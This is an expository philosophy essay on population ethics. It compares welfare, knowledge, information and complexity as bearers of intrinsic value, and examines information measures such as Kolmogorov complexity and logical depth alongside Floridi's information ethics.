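# Information, complexity and welfare as bearers of value in population ethics

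## What it means to ask which things carry value

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its questions arise when parents decide whether to have another child and when governments consider policies that will change how many people are ever born. Most population ethicists judge outcomes by welfare, meaning how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. A smaller group of philosophers and scientists think that knowledge, information or intricate structure is good in itself, whether or not it makes anybody's life go better. Others treat welfare as central but think that variety among lives also matters.

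Three imaginary worlds illustrate the disagreement. In Crowd, a hundred billion people live happy lives that are almost indistinguishable from one another. Library has only one billion people, each just as happy, but over their history they have built up an enormous body of science, music and literature. No person or animal has ever lived in Clockwork, but it is full of ordered structure, with chemical cycles and rock formations more intricate than anything on Earth. Someone who only adds up welfare values Crowd a hundred times as much as Library and gives Clockwork no value. Someone who cares about knowledge for its own sake may prefer Library. Someone who ranks Clockwork above a void must believe that something can be good even if there is nobody for it to be good for.

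The standard literature sets this choice aside. The philosopher Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that nearly all of it describes a world by listing who exists and how well off each person is. She leaves open whether other things, such as shared culture, matter independently, and assumes only that one can hold them fixed while comparing welfare. These other things differ between the worlds Crowd, Library and Clockwork.

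### Intrinsic value and its bearers

A thing has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake, and extrinsic value when it is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The chain of reasons eventually ends in something that is good for its own sake, and everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from that. Everyone in this debate accepts that a scientific archive has extrinsic value, since it helps doctors cure diseases and gives people something to read, but they disagree about whether it also has intrinsic value.

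In 1903, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing a thing's value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He later used a related comparison to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad. Moore found it absurd that a hedonist must rank a world containing only pleasure above one that also contains knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, if the second world has slightly less pleasure.

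Many people share Moore's reaction, but welfarists, who think that the value of a world depends only on welfare, can share it too. Welfare may consist of more than pleasure. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) mentions true beliefs, accomplishments and experiences of beautiful objects among the things that philosophers have proposed as parts of a person's welfare. Welfarists can therefore say that the richer world is better because people lead better lives there. Clockwork is a better test, because it has no inhabitants whose lives could explain its value.

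A *bearer* of value is a thing that is good, such as a life, an experience, an object or a state of the world. A *value-making property* is the feature that makes it good. If a pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, the experience is the bearer and its pleasantness is the value-making property.

The claim that complexity matters may be about which things bear value or about which features make them good. Someone may use it to widen the class of bearers, so that a rainforest, a genome or a rock formation is good in itself if it is intricate enough. Someone else may accept only lives and experiences as bearers, as welfarists do, and count complexity among the features that make a life good. On the first view clockwork has value, possibly a great deal, but on the second it has none because it contains no lives to improve.

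Philosophers disagree about what kinds of thing can bear value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide range of answers. Moore accepted many kinds of bearer, describing books, states of mind and whole types of object as intrinsically good. Roderick Chisholm allowed only states of affairs, such as someone's being conscious. Miles Tucker argues that concrete things such as lives bear value and that nothing abstract can. Whether abstract things can bear value matters for information, because "information" can mean either an abstract pattern or a physical copy of it. A second copy of a book adds a concrete thing but no new pattern.

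There is room for a position between those of Clockwork's admirers and the welfarist. William Frankena's unusually comprehensive list of intrinsic goods includes truth, knowledge and understanding, and also "beauty, harmony, proportion in objects contemplated". The word "contemplated" implies an observer. This fits Moore's principle of organic unities, which holds that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts. His example was the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable, although the object alone and the bare consciousness alone are worth little or nothing. Similarly, a library worth almost nothing unread may be worth a great deal when well read, and the readers' welfare need not account for all of the difference.

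Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the value a thing has for its own sake from the value it has because of its internal features. This distinction matters for duplicates, which are lives or experiences qualitatively identical to others. In Monroe Beardsley's example, a rare stamp might be good for its own sake, though its rarity depends on how many other stamps there are. The encyclopedia uses "intrinsic" in the older sense of "for its own sake". In that sense, a life could have more intrinsic value because no other life is like it.

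### What "primary" can mean

A person who calls knowledge or complexity the primary value may mean several things. The strongest claim is that nothing else has intrinsic value, so happiness matters only insofar as it helps people gain knowledge. A weaker claim is that happiness has some intrinsic value, but knowledge always outweighs it. A still weaker claim is that knowledge matters most, but enough happiness can make up for a loss of knowledge.

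Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give exact definitions for the middle claim, about outweighing. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some sufficiently large amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Both relations violate the Archimedean property, which here means that for any amount of the higher good, some amount of the lower good is at least as good. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought virtue was superior to pleasure in this way.

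If knowledge were strongly superior to happiness, one trivial fact, such as the number of pebbles on some beach, would be better than the happiness of any number of people, which is hard to believe. Weak superiority seems much more reasonable, since it lets a mature science outrank any quantity of pleasure without implying that a single fact does. But Cato showed in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (2026) that weak superiority turns into strong superiority if swapping a part for something at least as good never makes a whole worse, and if one can compare any two wholes and rank them consistently. Suppose that ten discoveries of equal worth are together better than any number of pleasant afternoons, and that a million afternoons are at least as good as one discovery. Swapping each discovery in turn for a million afternoons never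 makes the whole worse, so ten million afternoons are at least as good as the ten discoveries. This contradicts the first supposition, so if ten discoveries are better than any number of afternoons, one discovery must be too.

Someone who thinks knowledge has value can still resist this argument by rejecting the swapping rule and holding that a discovery is worth more alongside other discoveries than alone. This view has some plausibility for science, where results support one another. But it makes the mature science an organic unity in Moore's sense, so its value can no longer be found by adding up the values of its parts.

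The claim that knowledge "counts most" has a different difficulty. It has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much knowledge of physics is being compared with how many happy years, and some philosophers doubt that any exchange rate between the two exists.

Arguments for knowledge or complexity differ in which of these readings they support. Moore's comparison, if it works, shows that pleasure is not the only good, but not how much the other goods matter. The judgement that Clockwork is better than a void would show only that complexity has some value. Superiority requires the judgement that it would be right to give up any amount of happiness for the sake of knowledge or structure, which far fewer people are willing to make.

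### Ranking populations by welfare

A *population axiology* ranks worlds from better to worse, including worlds with different inhabitants. It ranks whole histories, so it includes everyone who is ever born. The standard axiologies assign each life a number for its welfare, which is positive if the life is worth living, negative if it is worse than no life, and zero at the boundary.

On the *total view*, the better world is the one with the larger sum of welfare. A world of *N* people with average welfare *Q* has value *N* × *Q*, so 200 people at level 5 are as good as 100 people at level 10 (an example from the survey article *Population Ethics*). On the *average view*, only *Q* matters. *Critical-level views* subtract a fixed amount α from each person's welfare before adding, which gives *N* × (*Q* − α), so an extra person improves the world only if her welfare is above α. On *person-affecting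 views*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who exist or will exist anyway.

Suppose one world has 100 people at welfare level 10, and a larger world has the same 100 people, still at level 10, plus another 100 at level 2. The larger world is better on the total view, because total welfare rises from 1,000 to 1,200. It is worse on the average view, because the average falls from 10 to 6. It is also worse on a critical-level view that subtracts 3 from each person's welfare before adding, because the sum falls from 700 to 600. On a person-affecting view that counts only people who exist in both worlds, nobody has gained or lost, so neither world ranks above the other.

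*Variable value* views are a compromise between the total and average views. An extra person counts for less the more people there already are, and the ranking is close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for very large ones. The discount depends only on the number of people, whereas in theories of variety it matters how alike they are.

### The Repugnant Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox

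The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit stated in 1984. As Ryberg explains in *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), this is the claim that however well ten billion or more people live, one can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things equal, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The total view implies this because it adds up welfare across people. Ten billion people at level 100 have a trillion units of welfare between them, and slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 have more.

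Believing in the value of knowledge may change the verdict on Crowd and Library, but it does not by itself change the verdict on Parfit's two populations. The huge population cannot be judged worse for lacking science or art worth the name, because "other things equal" means that the two populations differ in nothing of value except welfare. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore call that conclusion a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all when other things are equal.

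Nor is the total view the only route to the conclusion. The *Mere Addition Paradox*, also Parfit's, reaches it from principles that most people accept before they have thought about totals. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, has a compact version with three worlds:

- World A has one million people at level 100.
- World A+ has the same million people at level 101, and 99 million more at level 1.
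- World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at level 3.

A+ is better than A by the *Benign Addition Principle*: a world improves if everyone already there becomes better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by *Non-anti-egalitarianism*, under which a world is better if it has the same people, a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare. It follows by *Transitivity* that Z is better than A. With suitable numbers, the same argument applies to any happy population, however large. Parfit's own "mere" addition left the original people as they were, but Huemer gives each of them one extra unit of welfare to forestall the reply that adding people may make a world neither better nor worse.

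Standard axiologies differ on which steps of the argument hold. On the total view, every step holds. On the average view, the benign addition makes things worse, because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. It also makes things worse on a critical-level view with a level of 5, because the value falls from 95 million to minus 300 million. The person-affecting view that counts only people who exist in both of the worlds being compared violates Transitivity. On this view, A+ is better than A because the original million people each gain a unit, and Z is better than A+ because all 100 million people exist in both and Z has the larger sum. But A is better than Z, because the original million fall from 100 to 3.

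Blocking the argument at Benign Addition leads to the *Sadistic Conclusion* that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 3, adding one person at level −1 lowers the value of the world by 4, while adding five people at level 2 lowers it by 5, so adding the one person with the bad life is better.

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, turned such clashes into formal proofs that no population axiology meets all of a short list of plausible conditions. Greaves observes that every theorem of this kind to date requires avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative, so anyone willing to accept the conclusion can avoid all these impossibility results. Huemer accepts it. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, go further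 and argue that no plausible axiology avoids it, so it should not count against any particular one. This is still a minority view, though the proofs have made it respectable.

### Separability

*Separability* is the principle that people who are the same in both options do not affect which option is better. The total view satisfies it and the average view does not. Suppose a couple could have a child with welfare 6. The child raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 5, and lowers it if they average 8. On the average view, the couple would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived to tell whether having the child makes the world better. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and it has persuaded many of them that the average view is wrong.

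Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, report that full separability and a few standard assumptions leave only a family of additive views, which includes the total view, critical-level views and views that give extra weight to the worse off. They do not think that every failure of separability is equally bad. If great inequality within a political community counts as a defect, the welfare of a child's future neighbours bears on whether adding her improves the world. That seems much less odd than a dependence on the welfare of ancient Egyptians.

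Separability matters here because many views that discount duplicates have to give it up. If a life adds less value when others like it exist, its contribution depends on who else exists, possibly in a distant galaxy. The Saturation View of the philosophers William MacAskill and Christian Tarsney has this feature, because it holds that near-duplicates of a good experience add ever less value, up to a limit. Organised complexity, which is rich structure that is neither repetitive nor random, raises the same issue if one measures it across a whole world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi instead gives some value to every existing thing, considered as a bundle of information. The table sets out each position in its simplest form.

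| Position | What carries value | What an added good life contributes | What a duplicate contributes | Can a world with nobody in it be good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Lives, through their welfare | Its welfare | As much as the original | No |
| Person-affecting views | Lives of particular people, through their welfare | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself | No |
| Saturation View | Experiences, through their welfare and variety | More, the less it resembles the others | Ever less, up to a limit | No |
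| Knowledge and achievement as goods | States of knowing and achieving | What the person comes to know or achieve, besides any welfare | Another knower, but no new discovery | No, if knowledge needs a knower |
| Floridi's information ethics | Every existing thing, as information | The value of one more thing | The same, if a copy counts as a new thing | Yes |
| Organised complexity | Richly structured things, alive or not | The structure it brings | Very little, if one measures the world as a whole | Yes |

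## How information and complexity are measured

Ranking Crowd, Library and Clockwork by their information or structure requires measuring how much of it each world contains. Mathematicians have several exact measures, which give very different answers even for simple objects. Three strings of a million bits (0s and 1s) can serve as examples. The first is all zeros. The second records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third is the first million binary digits of π.

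### Shannon entropy

The American engineer Claude Shannon introduced his measure in 1948 for the study of communication. *Shannon entropy* is the average number of bits it takes to report the outcome of a random source. If the source produces outcome *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so a million tosses have an entropy of a million bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because most of its tosses are easy to guess. A device that can print only zeros has an entropy of 0, and so does a device that can print only the digits of π.

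Shannon entropy is a property of the source of a message, not of the message itself. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however intricate the messages are. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send the complete works of Shakespeare or the score of a Beethoven symphony is sending one bit. A single world therefore can't be assigned a Shannon entropy without specifying which other worlds were possible and how probable each world was.

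One way around this is to take the probabilities from the string itself. *Organized Complexity* (Delahaye and Vidal, 2016) gives the formula for a string whose characters each have a fixed probability as the string's length times the entropy of one character. About half of a million binary digits of π are ones, so the formula gives about a million bits, the same as for the coin tosses. It doesn't take into account that every digit of π follows from a rule.

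### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts. It is a property of the individual string and requires no probabilities.

A program for the string of zeros needs a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits to write. A program for the digits of π needs the same 20 bits and a method for computing π, which probably takes no more than a few thousand bits. The coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that quotes the whole string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove this by counting. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 2^*k* has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more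 than 10 bits.

Noise therefore scores highest on both measures. If information in either sense were what makes a world good, the best world of a given size would be pure noise, and replacing every letter in Library's books with a random one would be an improvement. This objection to measuring value in bits seems decisive, and advocates of complexity accept it. Delahaye and Vidal call it an error to think that Kolmogorov complexity measures the value of information, since a program that needs a random string would work just as well with a different one.

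The physicist Bennett similarly argues in *Complexity in the Universe* that the number of bits in a genome is a poor guide to how well organised the animal is. A genome's information content reflects how much of it the need to survive leaves undetermined, and much of that content comes from accidents of evolution that could just as well have gone another way.

### Logical depth

Bennett himself proposes measuring the work it took to make an object. A fossil is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, while a heap of broken glass could have formed in a second. Delahaye and Vidal imagine a walker who finds a million binary digits of π carved on a tree trunk. The natural explanation is that something computed π, since nobody would believe that the digits got there by chance or that the carver had a list of a million arbitrary bits. In Bennett's proposal, the shortest program that produces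 an object represents its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time is the length of the history it describes.

Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, base an ethics on this idea and define logical depth as the running time of the shortest program. Bennett had considered that definition in 1988 and moved on from it, according to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). The problem is that the simplified definition would call a string deep if its shortest program is extremely slow, even when another program only a few bits longer prints it at once.

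Bennett's full definition of depth has two parameters. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that computes it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Such a program is a poor explanation of the object because it contains at least *s* bits of unexplained assumptions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he defines depth through probabilities. Suppose a computer that can run any program is given random bits as its program. A string *x* is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if runs of at most *t* steps contribute less than 1/2^*b* of the total probability of printing *x*, which is less than one in a million when *b* = 20. The parameter *b* works like the significance level in a test of the hypothesis that the object arose quickly. An object's depth therefore depends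 on the significance level chosen.

The string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Writing a program that computes for years before printing the zeros would not make them deep, because a shorter and faster program exists. The coin tosses are shallow too, because the program that contains them only has to print them.

Vidal and Delahaye exaggerate when they say that the first million digits of π have a large logical depth. An ordinary laptop computes a million binary digits of π in well under a second, and with the best methods the number of steps grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. Bennett is more careful, saying only that the second million digits might be deep and that nobody has proved it.

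He also describes a string that is certainly deep. For a million-bit string, the recipe is to simulate every computation of fewer than 2^1,000,000 steps and print the first million-bit string that such computations, on random input, produce with a probability below 2^−500,000. Such a string must exist, because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length and at most 2^500,000 of them can reach that probability. The recipe is short, so the string has a short program, though no physical computer could run it. No quick process has a realistic chance of printing the string, which is 2^1,000,000 steps deep with nearly 500,000 bits of confidence.

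| String of a million bits | Entropy of its source | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | About 20 bits, plus a very short program | Little more than the time to print it |
| Coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Little more than the time to print it |
| Digits of π | 0 bits | About 20 bits, plus a short program | Less than a second on a laptop |
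| Bennett's deep string | 0 bits | About 20 bits, plus a short program | At least 2^1,000,000 steps |

A rock that has lain still for a billion years is shallow if a computer can simulate its ageing quickly, so depth differs from age. An object can also be deep without being impressive. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can and argued that it was nearly as deep as the civilisation that made the beer, because nothing less than such a civilisation would plausibly have produced it. This suggests that an object can be deep without being valuable. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised things may be shallow, because their organisation lies in a long description and not in a long computation.

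### What duplicates add

Suppose that *x* is a complete description of one person's life and that a world contains *n* exact copies of that life. To describe them all, one needs the shortest program for *x*, a loop and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so

*K*(*n* copies of *x*) ≈ *K*(*x*) + log₂ *n*.

A billion copies therefore add about 30 bits. For comparison, Bennett estimates that two cells of the same animal share at least a hundred million bits. On the total view, by contrast, a billion copies of a happy life are a billion times as good as one.

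Some large numbers have short descriptions, as Grünwald and Vitányi explain. For example, 1,073,741,824 can be written as 2^30. A world with exactly that many copies of a person can therefore take fewer bits to describe than a world with slightly fewer copies. If value increased with description length, removing a few people could make the world better just because the remaining number took more bits to describe.

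The figure of 30 bits holds only for exact copies in a regular arrangement. If the copies are scattered at random, the description must include each one's position. The hundred billion people in Crowd are almost alike but not identical, and if each has a thousand random bits of individual detail, the description grows by a hundred trillion bits. Exact duplicates thus add almost nothing to Kolmogorov complexity, while trivial differences between near-duplicates add a great deal.

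Copying adds little depth either. Bennett's *slow growth law* holds that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, and copying is fast. Putting a single bacterium into a flask of sterile broth makes the contents much deeper at once, but its billions of descendants add little. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, recognises that this is awkward for using depth as a measure of good. Extra copies of a good book are worth little when one copy is safe, but he would like to believe that the happiness of many people is different.

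All of this assumes that one measures the world as a whole. One could instead measure each life separately and add up the results, so that a billion copies of a life would count a billion times. Of the two methods, only adding up separate lives respects separability.

### Coffee, cream and sophistication

*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) looks for a measure that gives low values to both order and noise. Its example is a cup of coffee with cream on top, which starts as two neat layers, develops swirls and tendrils, and ends up uniformly brown. Entropy rises throughout, but the interesting structure seems to appear and then vanish.

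The researchers simulated the cup as a square grid in which each cell held a particle of coffee or cream, with the cream starting in the top half. At each step, the program swapped one neighbouring pair of unlike particles. To estimate entropy, they compressed the full grid with the file compressor gzip and recorded the file size. To estimate structure, they first blurred the grid by averaging each cell with its neighbours, which removes the random detail and leaves the large shapes. They then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result.

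Estimated entropy rose and levelled off, while estimated structure rose and then fell. Peak entropy grew with the number of particles, but peak structure grew only with the grid's side length.

In a second version, the cream particles could pass freely through one another. Most of the apparent rise and fall in structure there came from sorting the cells into categories, because small random fluctuations pushed cells back and forth across the boundary between two categories. After the researchers corrected for this, the curve was nearly flat, and they proved that structure never becomes large in this version. For the version with swaps, they have only simulation results. Compression can only set an upper limit on a pattern's complexity, because it cannot rule out a shorter description.

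Blurring is a crude way to separate structure from noise. *Sophistication*, an idea that goes back to Kolmogorov, is more exact. It uses a set of strings of which *x* is a typical member, so that the set captures the regularities of *x* and everything else about *x* is noise. The description of the set and the bits that pick *x* out of it must together be nearly as short as the shortest program for *x*. The sophistication of *x* is the length of the shortest program that lists such a set. For the coin tosses, the set can be all million-bit strings. For the zeros, it can contain the string alone. Both sets have very short programs, so sophistication is low in both cases, as it should be.

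Sophistication is also low for the cup of coffee at every stage, including when the tendrils are visible. The starting state and the rule for swapping are both simple, so a short program can list all the likely states after a given number of steps, and the actual state is almost always a typical member of that list. The same is true of any world that grew from a simple beginning under simple laws of chance. If our universe is like that, its complete state almost certainly has low sophistication, despite all the life in it. It would then have little value under a moral theory that valued the sophistication of whole worlds.

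Bennett's deep string also has low sophistication, because its program is short. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that the two measures nearly coincide, but they do so only if a depth of n steps is converted to the length of the shortest program that runs for at least n steps before halting. On that scale even 2^1,000,000 steps is a small depth, so the string's low sophistication is consistent with the proof.

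The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd define *effective complexity* as the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities. Critics complain that an observer has to decide which features count as regular, as *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth* (Deacon and Koutroufinis, 2012) reports. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the measure depend on the observer. It defines the *epiplexity* of some data as the length of the program that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed amount of computing time. An encrypted message is then noise to anyone who cannot break the code, but may be full of structure to someone who can. This is sensible for choosing data to train a machine, which is the paper's aim, but using epiplexity to measure intrinsic value would require a reason to prefer one observer's computing power to another's.

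### Which difficulties matter for ethics

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity, and the same is true of logical depth and sophistication. Compressors give an upper limit, but it may be far too high. Gzip, for example, finds no pattern in the digits of π and treats them like coin tosses. According to Finzi and colleagues, every formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Nobody could prove that our million coin tosses have a complexity of even 10,000 bits, though almost every such string does.

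Uncomputability makes the quantity harder to measure but does not undermine the theory. When a colleague at a conference suggested that the quantity was undefined, Bennett replied that it was uncomputable but still well defined. Similarly, nobody will ever know the welfare of everyone who has lived or will live, but few people count that as an argument against the total view. People who acted on a theory of complexity would still have to rely on proxies, though, and a proxy such as gzip makes systematic errors.

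A more serious problem is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the chosen machine or programming language. The variation is limited, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another. At the same conference, the physicist Andreas Albrecht asked about a computer that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H", so that the genome has almost no complexity on that machine. Bennett answered that such a computer is not simple, and that it changes the complexity of any string by no more than the information in the genome. A change of that size hardly matters for vast worlds, but it could reverse the ranking of two orchids, and then there would be no fact about which was more complex.

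Logical depth varies more with the choice of machine. A task that takes *t* steps on one standard machine may take about *t*² on another. Suppose one world contains two separate objects, each of depth 1,000, and another contains a single object of depth 1,500. The first world has the larger sum, 2,000 against 1,500. If the second machine squares all the running times, the sums become 2,000,000 and 2,250,000, and the ranking reverses. Anyone who wants to add up depths across a population needs a reason to prefer one machine.

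The most serious difficulty is that physical things "do not come readily encoded as numbers" (a phrase Deacon and Koutroufinis take from Lloyd and Heinz Pagels), so someone has to turn them into strings. A cup of mixed coffee looks uniformly brown to the naked eye, but a list of its molecules and their positions would have some 10^25 entries and contain far more information than all the books ever written. In classical physics, the amount of information grows without limit as the description becomes finer. The question whether Clockwork contains more structure than Library therefore has no answer until someone fixes the level of detail.

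If the relevant level of description is the one human beings find interesting, the value of Clockwork depends on observers, which its admirers wanted to avoid. Aaronson and colleagues reply that physics makes some choices natural. Because forces act between neighbouring particles, it makes sense to average over neighbouring cells rather than random ones. But they still had to choose the size of the region to average over by trial. The physicist Wojciech Zurek suggested, in the discussion of Bennett's paper, that observers who can communicate easily will also agree on which levels of description are simple. That would explain why human beings agree, but not show that things have value at the level they agree on.

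### Information that is about something

None of these measures requires a string to mean anything, and neither does integrated information, a proposed measure of consciousness. An accurate railway timetable and a copy with shuffled departure times have about the same length and Kolmogorov complexity, but only the accurate one is useful for catching a train. Philosophers call the kind of information it contains *semantic information*, and one common definition is "well-formed, meaningful, and truthful data". Vidal and Delahaye avoid the notion because they find it too hard to define.

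Knowledge also requires someone who knows. An accurate star catalogue on a planet without readers contains semantic information, but nobody there knows any astronomy. A person can also gain knowledge when the information in the world hardly grows. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so the theorems together have low Kolmogorov complexity. Yet, as Finzi and colleagues note, mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms alone.

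Requiring information to be true does not solve the problem of noise, however. An accurate record of a million coin tosses is true and about something, and a person who memorised it would know a million facts. Anyone who thinks knowledge is good in itself must either give those facts some value or explain why a proof or a scientific theory is worth more than a list.

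## Floridi's view that everything has value as information

Luciano Floridi's theory escapes the problem of noise because he values existing things, not messages or records as such. He calls these things information because one can describe any of them as a bundle of data. He developed this theory, called *information ethics*, at Oxford in the late 1990s as a foundation for computer ethics, which until then had dealt with hacking, privacy and software theft case by case. Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, complained that most philosophers took computer ethics no more seriously than they would take an ethics of carpentry. His remedy was to start from the *moral patient*, the philosophical term for whatever is on the receiving end of an action, and to ask what is good for it.

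### Information objects and the infosphere

An *information object* is a thing considered as a package of data and operations. The data specify what the thing is and what state it is in, and the operations determine how it responds when something acts on it. The idea comes from object-oriented programming, which builds software from such packages. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Floridi gives the example of a chess pawn. Its data are its colour and position, and its operations are the rules by which it moves, captures and becomes another piece. Players who lose the wooden piece can replace it with a cork, because the wood was only a placeholder for the pawn.

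Whether something looks like a package of data depends on which of its features one considers. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi imagines overhearing three people discuss an unnamed object. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a tinkerer mentions its replacement engine, and an economist mentions its stable market value. They could be talking about a car, a motorcycle or a plane. Floridi calls each person's selection of features a *level of abstraction*. At a chemist's level, a human being is mostly water. At the informational level, a human being, a book and a stone are all information objects, though he does not claim that they are only that.

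The *infosphere* is all of reality described in this way, including all information objects, the processes they undergo and the relations between them. It contains stars, stones and computer files, as well as dead ancestors and future generations. In 1999 Floridi included everything that is logically possible, which excludes only contradictions such as a round square.

### Being and entropy in place of life and suffering

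Many environmental philosophers hold that life is good in itself and suffering bad in itself. Floridi keeps this structure but replaces life with being and suffering with *entropy*. By entropy he means the destruction or corruption of information objects. For example, a fire that burns a manuscript to ash destroys it, while damp that makes half its pages illegible corrupts it, leaving a different and poorer object.

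Floridi insists that he does not mean entropy in the physicist's sense. If he did, restoring a painting would make the world worse, because the heat from the restorer's body increases physical entropy. In Floridi's sense, restoring the painting reduces entropy.

Floridi's entropy also differs from Shannon's. Shannon's entropy rises with the information in a message, whereas Floridi equates entropy with a loss of form, pattern or content. A footnote in Floridi's 1999 paper confuses the two by stating that in information theory a message has less entropy the more information it contains. On Floridi's concept, replacing the text of Library's books with random letters would increase entropy and make the world worse, which is the right verdict. But departing from Shannon leaves him without a formula for entropy.

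He sums up the duties of a moral agent in four laws, which he numbers from zero. Put as instructions, they are:

- Law 0: do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
- Law 1: prevent entropy in the infosphere.
- Law 2: remove entropy from the infosphere.
- Law 3: promote the flourishing of information objects and of the infosphere as a whole.

It is worse to break a lower-numbered law than a higher-numbered one. Few actions satisfy all four, and Floridi accepts that most actions we call good cause some entropy but leave the infosphere better on balance. He also holds that an increase in entropy is never morally justified, even when it is unavoidable, and that no later benefit can redeem the torture of a child. These claims are hard to reconcile. Someone who fells a tree to build a school, for example, destroys one thing but leaves the infosphere richer, so she has done something good on balance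 but also something that can never be justified.

### The argument that everything has some value

Part of Floridi's case is historical. Moral concern once stopped at fellow citizens and has since spread to all human beings, to animals and, for some people, to every living thing. Floridi thinks it would be arbitrary to stop there. But the reasons for the earlier extensions do not apply to stones. Animals can suffer, and even a plant can thrive or sicken, so drawing the line at feeling or at life is not arbitrary, even if it may be the wrong place to draw it.

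A second argument starts from Kant, who held that only free and rational beings have dignity and that everything else has merely a price. Floridi (1999), in *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?*, objects that this division leaves no room for the common view that dogs have some dignity, though less than human beings. His main counterexample is Mary, who was born brain-dead and will never be capable of a free action. If dignity requires freedom, Mary has none, and surgeons may take her organs.

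Floridi considers several ways in which a Kantian might protect her:

- It is logically possible for Mary to be free. But it is also logically possible for a chicken to be free.
- Mary is potentially free because she is human. But a potential can disappear for good, as a man who loses his legs loses the potential to run a marathon, and Mary never had the capacity at all.
- Mary would have been free if things had gone normally. This shows only that she would have deserved respect in that case.

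Floridi concludes that Mary's claim to respect must come from something she shares with a wider class of beings, and he suggests that this is being a living organism capable of feeling. But he thinks Mary's corpse, which is neither alive nor sentient, would still deserve some respect, as Hector's did when Achilles dragged it behind his chariot in the *Iliad*. That leaves the corpse's being an information object as the source of the respect it deserves.

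The example is flawed because Mary, who is brain-dead from birth, also lacks the ability to feel. Her corpse could also matter for other reasons. It is the body of a particular person with a particular family, and few people feel the same way about a piece of wood of similar size.

Floridi's most explicit argument adapts one by the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who wanted to show that all living things have intrinsic value because they can be better or worse off. Floridi replaces benefit and harm with the broader notions of enhancement and damage:

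1. A thing deserves moral respect if and only if it has intrinsic value.
2. A thing has intrinsic value if and only if one can enhance or damage it and its existence as that thing is good.
3. Every existing thing meets both conditions.
4. Therefore every existing thing has some intrinsic value and deserves some respect.

The conclusion follows, but the third premise assumes the point in dispute, that the existence of every single thing is good. The new version also has trouble with an example that Floridi uses against Taylor. Floridi points out that God, if God exists, deserves respect although nothing can benefit or harm God. But presumably nothing can enhance or damage God either, so God fails the revised test too.

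### Brey's alternative

The philosopher Philip Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees that some inanimate things deserve respect and that Floridi has refuted the view that only human beings matter. But he denies that everything therefore deserves respect. Organisms, rocks and monuments might each have intrinsic value for a different reason, in which case there is no common minimum to look for.

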